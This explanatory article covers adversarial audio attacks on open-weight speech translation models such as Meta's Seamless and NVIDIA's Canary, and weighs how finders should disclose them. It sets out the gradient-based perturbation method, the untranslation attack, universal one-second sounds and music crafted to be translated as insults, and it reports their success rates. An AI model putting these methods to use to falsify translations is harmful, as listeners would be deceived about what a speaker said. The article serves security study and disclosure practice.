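# Responsible disclosure of adversarial vulnerabilities in publicly released speech translation models

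## Open speech translation models, adversarial audio and vulnerability disclosure

A speech translation model takes speech in one language and produces text or speech in another. Some developers, including Meta and NVIDIA, let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Models released this way are called open-weight models. Whoever downloads the weights can run the model, build a product on it, or use it to search for recordings that sound normal to a listener but that the model mistranslates. A recording deliberately altered to have this effect is called an adversarial example. Researchers have published two attacks of this kind on Meta's Seamless models.

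Anyone who finds such a vulnerability must decide whom to tell and when. With ordinary software, security researchers customarily report the weakness privately to the people responsible for the program, give them time to repair it, and then publish. They call this responsible disclosure or, more neutrally, coordinated disclosure. It is less clear that this custom suits a model that thousands of strangers may already have copied. Some people would still follow it, some would publish at once, and others would try to warn everyone affected.

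### From a French sentence to an English one

An older design for speech translation, the cascade, uses a separate program for each step. To translate the spoken French sentence *Le train part à huit heures* into English, a speech recogniser transcribes the French, a text translator turns the transcript into English, and a synthesiser reads the English aloud if the user wants audio. An end-to-end model translates the French audio into English text with a single network.

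Most such networks have two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. NVIDIA's *Canary 1B v2*, a model of 978 million parameters, takes audio at 16,000 samples per second, so the two seconds of French arrive as 32,000 numbers. Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) report in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* that the encoder first shortens its input by a factor of eight, to one step for every 80 milliseconds, which leaves about 25 steps for this sentence. Each step is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the sound at that moment. Further layers then mix information between the steps, so that the vector for *huit* also reflects the words around it. Meta's encoder does the same job with 24 layers and roughly 600 million parameters. *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (2025) reports that Meta's researchers trained it on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled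 speech before they taught it any translation.

The decoder writes the English one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Canary has 16,384 of them to choose from. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token, given the audio x and the tokens already written:

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The decoder in Seamless is autoregressive, meaning that it scores each possible next token based on the tokens before it. After "The train", for example, "leaves" should score high and "potato" very low. Seamless keeps the five most promising partial translations at each step and outputs the best one at the end. If an attacker can force one wrong word early on, the rest of the sentence tends to change to fit it.

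The user sets the output language with a language token, a marker that the decoder receives before it generates its first word. Canary receives two, one for the source language and one for the target. From the same French recording, the same weights produce an English translation if the source token is French and the target token is English, or a French transcript if both are French.

Canary outputs only text, whereas Seamless can also produce speech. *Seamless* (2023), Meta's paper on the second version of the model, describes speech-to-speech translation in two stages, speech to text and then text to "units", which are entries in a learned inventory of 10,000 short sound patterns. A vocoder then turns the units into a waveform. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) reports that text output uses only the speech encoder and the text translator,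 while speech output also uses the text-to-unit module and the vocoder, starting from the translated text. An attack that corrupts the translated text therefore corrupts the speech too, and the listener hears a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

### The open models and their terms

Meta released SeamlessM4T v2 on 30 November 2023. Meta's *Seamless Communication* page lists it with three related models: SeamlessStreaming, which starts translating before the speaker has finished, SeamlessExpressive, which preserves the speaker's tone and vocal style, and Seamless, which combines them. The large SeamlessM4T model has 2.3 billion parameters. It accepts speech in 101 languages and produces text in 96 and speech in 36, including English. Willison noted in *Seamless Communication*, when the model came out, that it fits in a 9 GB file.

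Meta restricts how people can use its openly released speech translation models. The *seamless-m4t-v2-large* page on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for such models, lists the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people copy and adapt the model for noncommercial purposes if they give credit. SeamlessExpressive has separate terms: Meta's *Seamless Licensing Agreement 2023* (2023) limits it to noncommercial research, and the *Seamless Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits certain uses, including illegal ones.

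NVIDIA released Canary 1B v2 on 14 August 2025 under a more permissive license, CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with credit to NVIDIA. The model covers 25 European languages and translates only to or from English. Its Hugging Face page shows 41,695 downloads in a single month, but the number of users could be higher or lower, since one person can download the file many times and one company can serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

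The licences affect who could be harmed, because they let companies build paid products on Canary but not on SeamlessM4T. Lawful users of SeamlessM4T are therefore mostly researchers, hobbyists and charities, while Canary's users may include businesses unknown to NVIDIA. Some people will ignore the SeamlessM4T licence, and a finder has no way to count them.

SeamlessM4T v2 is almost three years old but is still a standard baseline. In June, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) tested 1,248 combinations of system and language in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*. Two of their four end-to-end systems were versions of SeamlessM4T, and the other two were Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba's general-purpose models for speech, text and images. They also built cascades from parts such as OpenAI's Whisper, Mistral's Voxtral-Small and Google's Gemma-4. No design was always best.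 The best and worst differed by more than 30% in how natural the voice sounded and how well it matched the speaker, but by only a few points in translation quality. In August, *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality in Many-to-Many Speech-to-Text Translation* (2026) also used SeamlessM4T v2 as a baseline, alongside Qwen3-Omni and a hosted Gemini model from Google.

Canary 1B v2 is also in use. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) cites it alongside newer NVIDIA releases such as Nemotron 3.5 ASR and Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, whose names suggest transcription rather than translation. The larger shift is in design, where Sekoyan and colleagues describe a growing practice of replacing the decoder with a pre-trained large language model and connecting it to a speech encoder through a small adapter. Such a model still generates one token at a time, so the attack described below applies to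 it in much the same form.

### Adversarial examples and why public weights make them cheap

Write x for the original recording, d for the change that the attacker adds, and f for the model. The attacker's problem is then:

find d, with |d| ≤ ε, such that f(x + d) meets the attacker's aim.

|d| is the size of the change, for instance the largest alteration to any single sample, and ε (epsilon) is a limit that the attacker sets to keep the change hard to hear. If samples run from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the attacker may move each of the 32,000 numbers by no more than 0.01. A small ε does not guarantee silence, because human hearing does not work by the largest sample, and a faint hiss is often audible in a quiet recording. Some attackers drop the strict limit altogether and use a sound that people can hear but would take for something harmless, such as music.

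The attack's aim also needs to be stated. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong translation, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "The train leaves at nine", which is harder. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the stated aim, so a rate of 90% is hard to interpret without knowing which aim was chosen. Papers often shorten the term to ASR, which is also the usual abbreviation for automatic speech recognition. A universal perturbation, one fixed sound that makes the model fail on many different recordings, would be the most dangerous in practice because the attacker would not need to know in advance what the speaker will say.

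To find d, an attacker can borrow the machinery of training. Meta's researchers trained SeamlessM4T partly by minimising the negative log-probability of the correct translation, added up over its tokens. Each training step nudged the weights in whatever direction made the right words more probable. An attacker freezes the weights, puts the false sentence y* in place of the right one, and nudges the audio:

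minimise −Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁, x + d), keeping |d| ≤ ε.

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each of the 32,000 samples to make "nine" more likely. The attacker moves each sample slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times. For a universal perturbation, the attacker adds up the loss over many recordings and looks for a single d that lowers the total.

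This is a white-box attack, which the attacker computes with full access to the weights. An attacker using a hosted service can only send audio and read the text that comes back. The simplest way to estimate the gradient would be to alter one sample of the audio at a time and observe the result, but this takes about 32,000 requests for a single adjustment to the audio and assumes the service returns probabilities as well as words. Better methods need far fewer requests, but each request still takes time or costs money, and the operator can log it, slow it down or block the account. An attacker who downloads the model faces none of these obstacles. NVIDIA gives 6 GB of memory as the minimum for loading Canary. Computing gradients takes more, but a single good graphics card should be enough.

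Developers test their models on difficult audio, but these tests don't measure resistance to adversarial perturbations. NVIDIA mixed recordings of English speech with music and noise and measured Canary's word error rate, which was 2.18% with almost no noise, 5.08% when the noise was as loud as the speech, and 19.38% when it was louder than the speech. Meta's researchers found SeamlessM4T v2 about 42% more resilient to background noise than Whisper. According to *Seamless*, they also ran the first known red-teaming exercise for this kind of translation, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. Ordinary noise is random with respect to the model, whereas an adversarial perturbation is found by searching for the model's worst case. A model can therefore work well in a noisy café and still fail on a far quieter signal computed to attack it.

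### Disclosure and the people involved

Koch, Hartung and colleagues, in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, distinguish three ways of disclosing a weakness. In private disclosure, the finder tells the responsible party and never publishes. Attackers learn nothing from the report, but the responsible party can ignore it and leave the weakness for someone else to find. Full disclosure means publishing every detail immediately, which puts pressure on the responsible party but tells attackers about the weakness before anyone has repaired it. In responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the weakness privately and sets a deadline after which the details become public. The agreed silence before that date is called an embargo, and how long it should last is disputed. Koch and colleagues call responsible disclosure the accepted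 standard in security research.

The steps described are much the same for every mode of disclosure. The finder identifies the problem, makes sure that it can be reproduced, works out who is responsible, and sends that party a report with instructions for repeating the result. Problems caused by adversarial audio are easy to reproduce, since a sound file and the name of the model version are usually enough, but working out who is responsible is harder.

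Four roles recur in these cases. The finder discovers the attack. The developer trains the model. Meta and NVIDIA are developers, and both have a channel for security reports. NVIDIA links to its channel from Canary's page. Meta directs people who find security bugs in the Seamless code to its bounty programme, which pays for reports, and asks them not to post the bug in public. People disagree about whether a mistranslated recording is a security bug. The deployer runs the model in a product or service. For example, *Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents* (2026) adapts the related Canary Flash models to telephone contact centres, though for transcription rather than translation. The coordinator passes reports between the others when they cannot find or do not trust each other. Government agencies such as CISA in the United States do this for conventional software.

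Koch and colleagues use a slightly different list, which can cause confusion. They have in mind something like a phone app, so their "developer" is the company that makes the app, and their "supplier" is the firm that wrote a faulty component inside it. If the app contains a speech model from Meta or NVIDIA, that firm is the supplier, and the app company is what this field would call the deployer. Koch and colleagues also include the platform that distributes the software, which here is Hugging Face. A finder who follows their scheme might have to report to several parties at once.

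With a hosted service, the finder's tests run on the operator's machines, where they may breach the terms of use or disturb other customers, and the operator may notice them. When the operator changes the model, every user gets the change. With an open-weight model, the finder works on a private copy, disturbs nobody and leaves no trace that the developer could see, but the developer does not control the other copies. NVIDIA offers Canary models both ways. Customers use its *canary-1b-asr* over the internet under trial terms, and NVIDIA could change that model overnight. Vokra's *canary 1b v2* is a converted copy of the downloadable weights, which Vokra publishes from its own account, as the licence allows. If NVIDIA replaced its own file, Vokra's copy and those on private disks would stay the same until their holders updated them.

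## Two attacks on Meta's Seamless models and how they were reported

Both published attacks on Seamless used private copies of the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Translators Refuse to Translate*, made the model repeat a speaker's words in the original language instead of translating them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, made Seamless and NVIDIA's Canary produce insults that nobody had spoken. Each paper has ten authors, six of whom worked on both. Both papers claim to be the first on adversarial attacks against speech translation, and neither cites the other. *When Translators Refuse to Translate* includes a short statement that the authors told Meta, while the March 2025 version of *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* has no disclosure statement.

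### Why the language token does not hold

Wu and colleagues call their method the untranslation attack. When an English speaker's words should be translated into German, the attack makes them come out as a more or less accurate English transcript, which is useless to a listener who knows only German.

The language token should prevent this, but it only shifts the scores the decoder gives to possible next tokens. In SeamlessM4T v2, the language token comes second in the decoder's input, after a marker that opens the sequence. It affects the scores through attention, the mechanism by which the network weighs earlier tokens when it scores the next one. English words stay in the vocabulary, so the decoder can still choose them. The same weights must also produce English text from English speech, because Seamless transcribes as well as translates.

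To measure how strongly the source language influences the output, the researchers gave the model English speech and recorded the token it ranked first when set to transcribe (such as "Hello") and when set to translate into French (such as "Bonjour"). They then compared the raw scores of both tokens during translation. The French tokens averaged 15.05, the English ones 7.35, and the vocabulary as a whole 1.09. A model turns such scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so at these averages "Bonjour" would be about 2,200 times as probable as "Hello", and an ordinary user would never notice a problem. But "Hello" would still be about 500 times as probable as a typical token, so an attacker can make the model output English instead of French much more easily than an arbitrary word.

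The paper suggests three possible causes but includes no experiment that separates them. The developers trained the model on transcription and translation together, some of the training text keeps foreign words untranslated, and the language token works as a prompt, which other evidence can outweigh during decoding.

### Why an ordinary attack did less damage

Before building their new attack, Wu and colleagues tried a familiar one on 500 French and 500 German recordings. They added a faint sound (ε = 0.01) computed to change the first token of the English translation. The wording changed, but most of the meaning survived. For example, "Does your arm hurt you?" became "Is your arm hurting?" Some sentences were mistranslated, including one about a man who became a knight, which ended with "and then the cavalry".

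To measure this, the researchers used a language model to turn each sentence into a vector, then calculated the cosine of the angle between the vectors from before and after the attack. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and its mean was 0.70 for French and 0.71 for German. The researchers also judged a set of French translations by hand, counting the ordinary attack as successful if any key information was lost. It succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 85% for the untranslation attack.

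The ordinary attack is rather easy to beat because it stops as soon as the first token changes, whether or not the meaning has changed. We can therefore infer little from the 28% about how Seamless would hold up against an attacker who kept going. Liu and colleagues did keep going, with a complete false sentence as the target, and were far more successful, though they mostly allowed a louder sound.

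### How the untranslation attack works

The attack takes its target from the model itself. The attacker first runs the recording with the language token set to English and records the probabilities that the decoder assigns to every token in its first few steps. Call one of these distributions Q. With the token set to German, the same recording gives a different distribution, P. The attacker then adjusts the added sound to bring P closer to Q, and measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

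KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. A conventional attack would target a probability of 1 for a single English token and 0 for all others. Wu and colleagues found that harder to achieve, probably because the model rarely produces such a sharp distribution on its own.

Forcing only the first token of the sentence was enough in 88.5% of cases. The training data contains few sentences that switch language halfway, so once the output begins "With great power", the decoder tends to finish in English. The main exceptions were sentences that open with a name. "Tom and Jerry" can begin a sentence in English or French, and one attack failed with the output "Tom and Jerry est une série comique d'animation". For such cases, the researchers added a second term to the calculation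 to reduce the decoder's attention to the language token.

Together, these refinements raised the average success rate only from 90.8% to 93.5%. Most of the attack's effect comes from the model's existing bias towards the source language, which suggests that another team could have exploited that bias with standard methods.

### Success on recordings

In the main test, Wu and colleagues drew 200 English recordings from each of six collections, including TED talks, audiobooks and speeches in the European Parliament, and had the models translate them into German. The attack succeeded on 93.3% of the recordings with SeamlessM4T v2 and on 95.8% with SeamlessExpressive. A partly translated sentence counted as a failure for the attacker. On the TED talks, SeamlessM4T v2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 24.2 to 5.1. In a further test on twelve pairings of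 English, French, German and Spanish, success ranged from 72.5% to 86% and was lowest for Spanish speech, which the model also transcribes less well. The attack took about a minute per recording for SeamlessExpressive on one gaming graphics card.

The paper's abstract highlights a success rate of 87.5% at a perturbation budget of only 0.001. In the published algorithm, the attack starts from a clip of background music at an amplitude of 0.1, and the budget limits how far the added sound may depart from that clip. The music is therefore about a hundred times larger than the budget, and a listener may well hear it. If the budget were the usual ε, hardly anyone could hear the added sound. The paper does not describe a run with the unaltered music alone, which would show how much of the effect comes from the optimised part.

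Thirty listeners rated the sound quality of the attacked recordings at 3.18 out of 5, against 3.62 for the originals. This modest difference is consistent with people noticing the added sound but taking it for background music. A victim would probably not suspect an attack from the audio, but they would notice that the translation was in the wrong language.

### One sound for any sentence

Wu and colleagues looked for a universal perturbation that could be used in live conversation. They first tried laying one fixed sound over whatever the person says, but every attempt failed. They then put the sound after the speech instead.

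A noise in the final second of a recording can change the first word of the translation as easily as the last, because Seamless encodes the whole recording before generating any text and its decoder uses the whole encoding at every step. In the older recurrent networks that earlier attacks targeted, a sound affected only the output at that moment and a few outputs after it.

A one-second sound computed on four speech collections together succeeded on 73.4% to 89.6% of the test recordings from each, or 79.15% on average. A sound computed only on TIMIT, a collection of clean studio speech, worked on 77.8% of other TIMIT recordings but on just 15% of Common Voice, where volunteers record themselves at home. In a separate test, shortening the sound from one second to half a second reduced its success rate from 76.5% to 17.1%. The limit on amplitude was 0.3, thirty times the default for single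 recordings, so people nearby would probably hear the sound.

The researchers then tried the sound in a 4.5 by 8 metre meeting room. Volunteers spoke English sentences of their own choice at about 60 decibels, roughly the level of conversation, and a phone one metre away played the sound after they finished. The attack never worked when the phone played at 50 decibels, but it worked 10% of the time at 60 and 40% of the time at 70, when the phone was clearly louder than the volunteer. The paper doesn't say how many trials were run, so these percentages may rest on very few sentences. The researchers hadn't prepared the sound for loudspeakers, echoes or microphones, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

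### Putting chosen words into the translation

Liu and colleagues tried something harder: altering recordings to make the model translate them as one of five chosen sentences, such as "You make me sick" and "Are you insane?". They paired each of twelve recordings, in six languages, with all five sentences, for a total of 60 attempts. With a limit of 0.1 on the added sound and English as the output language, the attack succeeded 52 times on the original large SeamlessM4T and 54 times on version 2. At a limit of 0.01, the figures fell to 32 and 25.

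An attempt counted as a success if the translation was close enough in meaning to the target sentence. To set the threshold, the researchers had ChatGPT write six paraphrases of each target and used the lowest similarity among them. This allows for rewordings such as "You should be ashamed" for "Shame on you", but the result depends on how loose the worst paraphrase was.

An attacker often won't know which language the listener has chosen. When Liu and colleagues optimised the sound for English output only, the same recording produced the intended insult in Italian in 14 of 60 cases. When they optimised for English, Mandarin, German and French at once, that figure rose to 53, even though Italian was not one of the four. They explain the increase by saying that Seamless maps different languages into a shared representation of meaning, so a sound that works in several of them comes closer to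 the meaning itself. They also found that some phrasings are easier to target than others. Repeatedly translating "Are you insane?" back and forth with Seamless turned it into "Are you crazy?", which was an easier target.

The paper describes the added sound as imperceptible, but its measurements make that hard to accept at the limit of 0.1. The attacked recordings at that limit scored around 1.4 on PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality whose scale ends at about 4.5. At 0.01 they scored about 2.4, slightly worse than recordings with random noise of the same strength. People could still follow the speech, but they would probably notice something wrong with it.

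The paper's second method avoids this problem because it doesn't require any speech. The researchers had noticed that Seamless translates music without speech into sentences. They used a music generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a tune remains. They adjusted the starting noise and the rhythm until the translation model translated the tune as the chosen insult. With English output, this worked for nine of ten target sentences on the large SeamlessM4T and for all ten on version 2. On Canary it worked for seven of ten, and for all ten when the researchers also optimised for French. The Canary model tested was an earlier 1B version that handles four languages, so the figures may not hold for Canary 1B v2.

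For the over-the-air test, the researchers simulated echoes and background speech while generating the music, then played it from a consumer speaker half a metre from a microphone or a phone. Across both models and all output languages, it produced the intended insult in 667 of 1,200 trials, or about 56%. The trials in each language aren't independent, because they used only six pieces of music played repeatedly. The paper also doesn't mention anyone speaking during playback, so music that works in a quiet room could still fail during a conference speech.

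The second attack could do more harm than the first. When the first attack produces English instead of German, the listener knows at once that the translation has failed and can ask for a human interpreter. But a listener who gets "Are you insane?" in fluent German may believe that the speaker said it. If the case for a private warning depends on how much harm an attack could do, it is stronger for the second paper, which has no disclosure statement.

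### The report to Meta

Wu and colleagues describe their disclosure to Meta in the ethics section at the end of the paper, under the heading "Responsible Disclosure". They say they worked only with publicly available models, to inform researchers and developers of the threat. They write, "We have responsibly shared our findings with Meta", and add that the purpose was to help Meta strengthen its systems.

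The researchers worked on private copies of the models, which spared live services and their users. That is a reasonable point in their favour, but it has no bearing on when the developer should hear about a weakness. "Publicly available" also slightly overstates access to SeamlessExpressive. According to the instructions Wu and colleagues published with their code, readers must complete a request form from Meta before they can get it.

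The second fact shows only that the authors reported to Meta before they finished the published text. The paper doesn't say when they contacted Meta, what they sent, or whether they wrote to the bounty programme, the researchers who built Seamless or someone else. "Findings" could mean a draft of the paper, or working code and a sound file that Meta's engineers could test the same day. The paper mentions no reply, agreed embargo or fix. The acknowledgements thank reviewers and funders, but nobody at Meta. The discussion of defences covers what a "model maintainer" could do, but doesn't mention anything that Meta did.

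The paper confirms only that Meta received a private report, not how long the company had to respond before publication. This missing detail doesn't mean that the report was late or careless, since ethics sections are short and companies sometimes ask finders not to publish their correspondence.

The statement also names only one recipient and mentions no warning to Hugging Face or to anyone who runs a copy. After the thirty volunteers had rated the recordings, the researchers did tell them about the purpose of the study and the security risks of adversarial attacks.

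### What the dates allow

The surviving dates come from release pages, conference pages and, in two cases, the papers' reference lists, which give access dates for web pages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | Meta releases SeamlessM4T v2 |
| 21 May 2024 | Liu and colleagues consult Meta's web page on Seamless |
| 30 August 2024 | Wu and colleagues consult the page of the language classifier that they use to score their attack |
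| Unknown | Wu and colleagues submit their paper to the USENIX Security Symposium |
| Unknown | Wu and colleagues share their findings with Meta |
| Unknown | Wu and colleagues put samples on a demo page and code on Zenodo, a public research archive |
| 2 March 2025 | Liu and colleagues post their paper, and a second version three days later |
| 13–15 August 2025 | The USENIX Security Symposium takes place in Seattle, with the untranslation attack on its programme |
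| Unknown | Any reply, embargo or fix from Meta |

The position of the undated rows is a guess. USENIX accepts papers in more than one round a year, and the conference page for Wu and colleagues' paper doesn't give the round. The final paper links to the demo page and the Zenodo archive, so both existed by the time it was finished, but either could have been public for months by then. If so, anyone who found it could have learned of the attack well before the conference.

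The entry for 30 August 2024 is the best evidence of when the work was under way. The classifier decides whether the output is in the source language, so the researchers were probably running or preparing their experiments by that date. The symposium opened 348 days later. Meta may have had most of a year before the presentation if the researchers wrote to it as soon as they had results, or only weeks if they wrote while preparing the final text. The published record fits either timeline, though the two would be very different examples of responsible disclosure.

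*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, co-written by six of the untranslation authors, became public in March 2025, 164 days before the symposium. From then on, anyone could read that people with Seamless's weights could attack it. If Meta and those authors had agreed to keep the untranslation attack quiet, the agreement either didn't cover this related work or had already ended. There may also have been no agreement.

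### The paper without a statement

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues call for better defences and say they hope to raise awareness of the problem, but they don't say whether they contacted Meta or NVIDIA. The paper has no ethics section, and its appendix doesn't mention disclosure.

They also released their code. The repository's introduction, under the title *Exploring Security Vulnerabilities in Multilingual Speech Translation Systems via Deceptive Inputs*, describes attacks on both Seamless and Canary, using altered speech and using music, and doesn't mention a report to either company. The change of title suggests that the authors revised the paper after March 2025, so a revised version could contain the statement the earlier one lacks.

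The attack may still have been reported, since researchers can contact a company privately without mentioning it in print. The two papers share six authors, so the message to Meta about the untranslation attack could even have covered both sets of results, although there is no mention of this in either paper. Whether anyone told NVIDIA is even less clear. Wu and colleagues tested only Seamless and had no reason to contact NVIDIA. Liu and colleagues showed that NVIDIA's Canary would translate a tune as an insult, but left no public record of having told the company.

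## The case for reporting to the developer before publishing

People who favour a private report want to give the developer a head start. An attacker who has the method and the weights can begin immediately, while the developer still has to confirm the result, decide what to do and reach its users. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such reports since 1988, gives the aim in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as reducing the adversary's advantage while the vulnerability is being mitigated. If nobody told NVIDIA about the musical attack on Canary before March 2025, its engineers could read the method no earlier than anyone who wanted to misuse it.

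Developers may put off fixing a problem that the public doesn't know about. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, reports that this happened when its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team now sets a deadline with every report. By 29 July 2025, it had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them before users could get a fix.

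Those figures come from the team itself and have no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. A graduate student who reports an adversarial audio file to Meta may not get the same attention, although setting a deadline should help.

The deadline also limits the risk that someone else finds the same weakness in the meantime. Project Zero thinks attackers regularly find the same weaknesses as researchers in ordinary software, and public weights make this easier still.

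A universal perturbation is a complete attack that anyone with a phone can play, so one of Project Zero's arguments applies poorly to audio attacks. The team thinks that publishing an unfixed bug at the deadline helps attackers very little, because a typical report covers only one part of an attack and building the rest takes skill. When the published attack is complete, advance notice to the developer is more valuable, but publishing at the deadline also does more harm if no protection is ready.

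### From a working attack to a public advisory

Two international standards describe the developer's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 (*Information technology*, 2020), on vulnerability disclosure, covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advice. ISO/IEC 30111 (*Information technology*, 2020), on vulnerability handling, covers the work inside the company, from verifying a report to releasing a remedy. Neither sets a deadline for the finder to apply. ISO/IEC 29147 makes a disclosure timeline an optional part of a vendor's policy. ISO/IEC registered a revision of that standard in October 2025.

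The finder should first confirm that the effect is real by downloading a fresh copy of the model's weights and testing the adversarial sound on recordings not used to compute it. The finder should also repeat the test with ordinary noise of the same loudness, since a model that fails on any loud noise has a different problem.

Next, the finder has to work out who is responsible. ISO/IEC define a vendor as whoever is responsible for remediating the vulnerability, which could be the developer, a maintainer or a service provider. CERT/CC once issued a notice covering every classifier trained by gradient descent, the method most neural networks use to adjust their weights. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* asks whom CERT/CC should have contacted, since the people who invented the algorithm could not fix the products that use it. The vendor is easier to identify when a sound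 defeats one named checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights), because the company that trained the model, such as Meta or NVIDIA, can release a successor.

Project Zero sends its reports only to the party that will develop the fix. It normally refuses when other affected organisations ask for a copy, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. This choice is disputed by people who would rather warn everyone affected.

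The company should acknowledge the report quickly. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, suggests doing so within two to three business days. The guide also recommends a separate channel for security reports, because customer support staff may overlook them or accidentally disclose them. If the company doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator to contact it. CERT/CC advises that nobody has to wait indefinitely for a vendor that is making no progress.

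The developer then triages the report by reproducing the attack and judging how serious it is. A developer of speech models may well decide that there is nothing to fix, because nobody designed the model to withstand such sounds. When a vendor declines to patch, Project Zero publishes the technical details and treats the matter as an ordinary bug. The same rule would work well for adversarial audio, because a company that denies having a security problem has little ground for asking the finder to keep the attack secret.

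If the developer accepts the report, the embargo continues while the developer works on a remedy. CISA and its partners warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, and that every additional participant makes a leak more likely. An embargo also binds only the people who agreed to it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out that anyone else who notices the weakness can publish it at any time.

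The remedy can be partial. ISO/IEC's definition includes changes that only mitigate a vulnerability, and CISA's guide mentions configuration changes and additional security controls. The developer of a translation service could train a more resistant model, screen incoming audio, or reject output in the wrong language. CISA also recommends letting the researcher check the remedy. The researcher should replay the old sound and also compute a new one against the changed system, because small changes to a model might defeat a particular sound without making a new one much harder to find.

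Finally, the developer, the finder or a coordinator publishes an advisory that identifies the affected products, the impact and the remedy. CISA and its partners discourage developers from fixing flaws without announcing them, because customers are then much less likely to install the update. If the developer disagrees with the finder's assessment, CERT/CC publishes the developer's statement too.

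In CERT/CC's outline, the people who run the product receive the advisory at this stage and then install the remedy. Willis (2025) of Project Zero argues that much of the delay comes earlier, when a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its product have not yet adopted it. This delay seems hard to track. The 3 November 2026 edition of Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, lists 57 resolved reports from this year, and for 46 of them the date when the first known user device received protection is "Unknown".

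To shorten that delay, Project Zero now announces each report within about a week, naming the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but giving no technical details. CERT/CC's advice on partial information is "Don't tease", because a rumour may be enough for a skilled person to find the weakness. Attackers would learn little from a notice with only Seamless's name and a date, since two published papers already show that the model can be fooled, but they would learn what to search for if the notice mentioned a one-second sound effective on most speech.

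### What starts and stops the clock

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the vulnerability, and later if the fix requires a difficult change, such as one to a technical standard. An older CERT/CC page counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor. The two start dates could differ by the time CERT/CC takes to forward the report, so a finder who reports through CERT/CC should ask which one applies.

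CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also thinks that without a dependable route to publication, finders often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy gives a vendor 90 days from notification to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that people have time to install it. A patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 leads to publication on day 113. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details that day.

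A vendor that has nearly finished a patch can ask Project Zero for 14 more days. Project Zero agrees only if the vendor commits to releasing the patch in that period, and then publishes on day 120. If attackers are already using the vulnerability against real users, the deadline is seven days instead of 90, with a possible extension of three. The two sides can always agree to publish earlier.

Project Zero rarely makes exceptions to these rules. Its policy page lists ten in 2,103 cases, including 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. It also applies the rules to its employer, Google. Of the six reports past their deadline on 3 November 2026, five concerned Android or Pixel products.

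The policy doesn't settle what counts as making a patch available for a speech model. Suppose NVIDIA adds a filter to its hosted Canary service on day 40. Starting the 30-day period then would make little sense, because the service's customers don't need to install anything and there is no patch for people who downloaded the model. A finder could avoid a dispute by stating in the report which event will start the 30-day period, such as the release of a new checkpoint or the publication of instructions for deployers.

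### Ninety days before a conference

Researchers usually have a publication date in mind. Black Hat and DEF CON, two large security conferences, take place in early August, and the USENIX Security Symposium usually follows soon after. CERT/CC often receives more reports a few months before these events, as speakers prepare their talks.

The symposium where Wu and colleagues presented the untranslation attack opened on 13 August 2025. A finder speaking that day would have had to report to the developer by the following dates for the embargo to end in time.

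| Rule and outcome | Details become public | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, no change to the schedule | Day 45 | 29 June 2025 |
| Project Zero, no patch | Day 90 | 15 May 2025 |
| Project Zero, patch on day 83 | Day 113 | 22 April 2025 |
| Project Zero, patch on day 90 or in the extra 14 days | Day 120 | 15 April 2025 |

The finder can't know which outcome will follow, so the safe date to report under Project Zero's rules is 15 April, about four months before the talk. If the finder reported on 15 May and the vendor released a patch on day 83, the publication date would fall after the conference. The vendor could agree to an earlier date but wouldn't have to.

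The finder also has to count back from the first publication, which may be a preprint or demo page rather than the talk. Liu and colleagues posted their paper on 2 March 2025. To give Meta and NVIDIA 90 days' notice, they would have had to report by 2 December 2024.

### An example report for one universal sound

CERT/CC's *Basic Vulnerability Report Form* asks for the affected product, a description of the weakness, how an attacker could use it, what the attacker gains, and how and when the finder discovered it. It also asks whether anyone is exploiting the weakness and when the finder plans to publish. These questions suit ordinary software, but reproducing an audio attack also requires details of the model, the sound and the tests.

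The following report is an illustration. The model, the companies and all the results are fictitious.

| Field | Entry |
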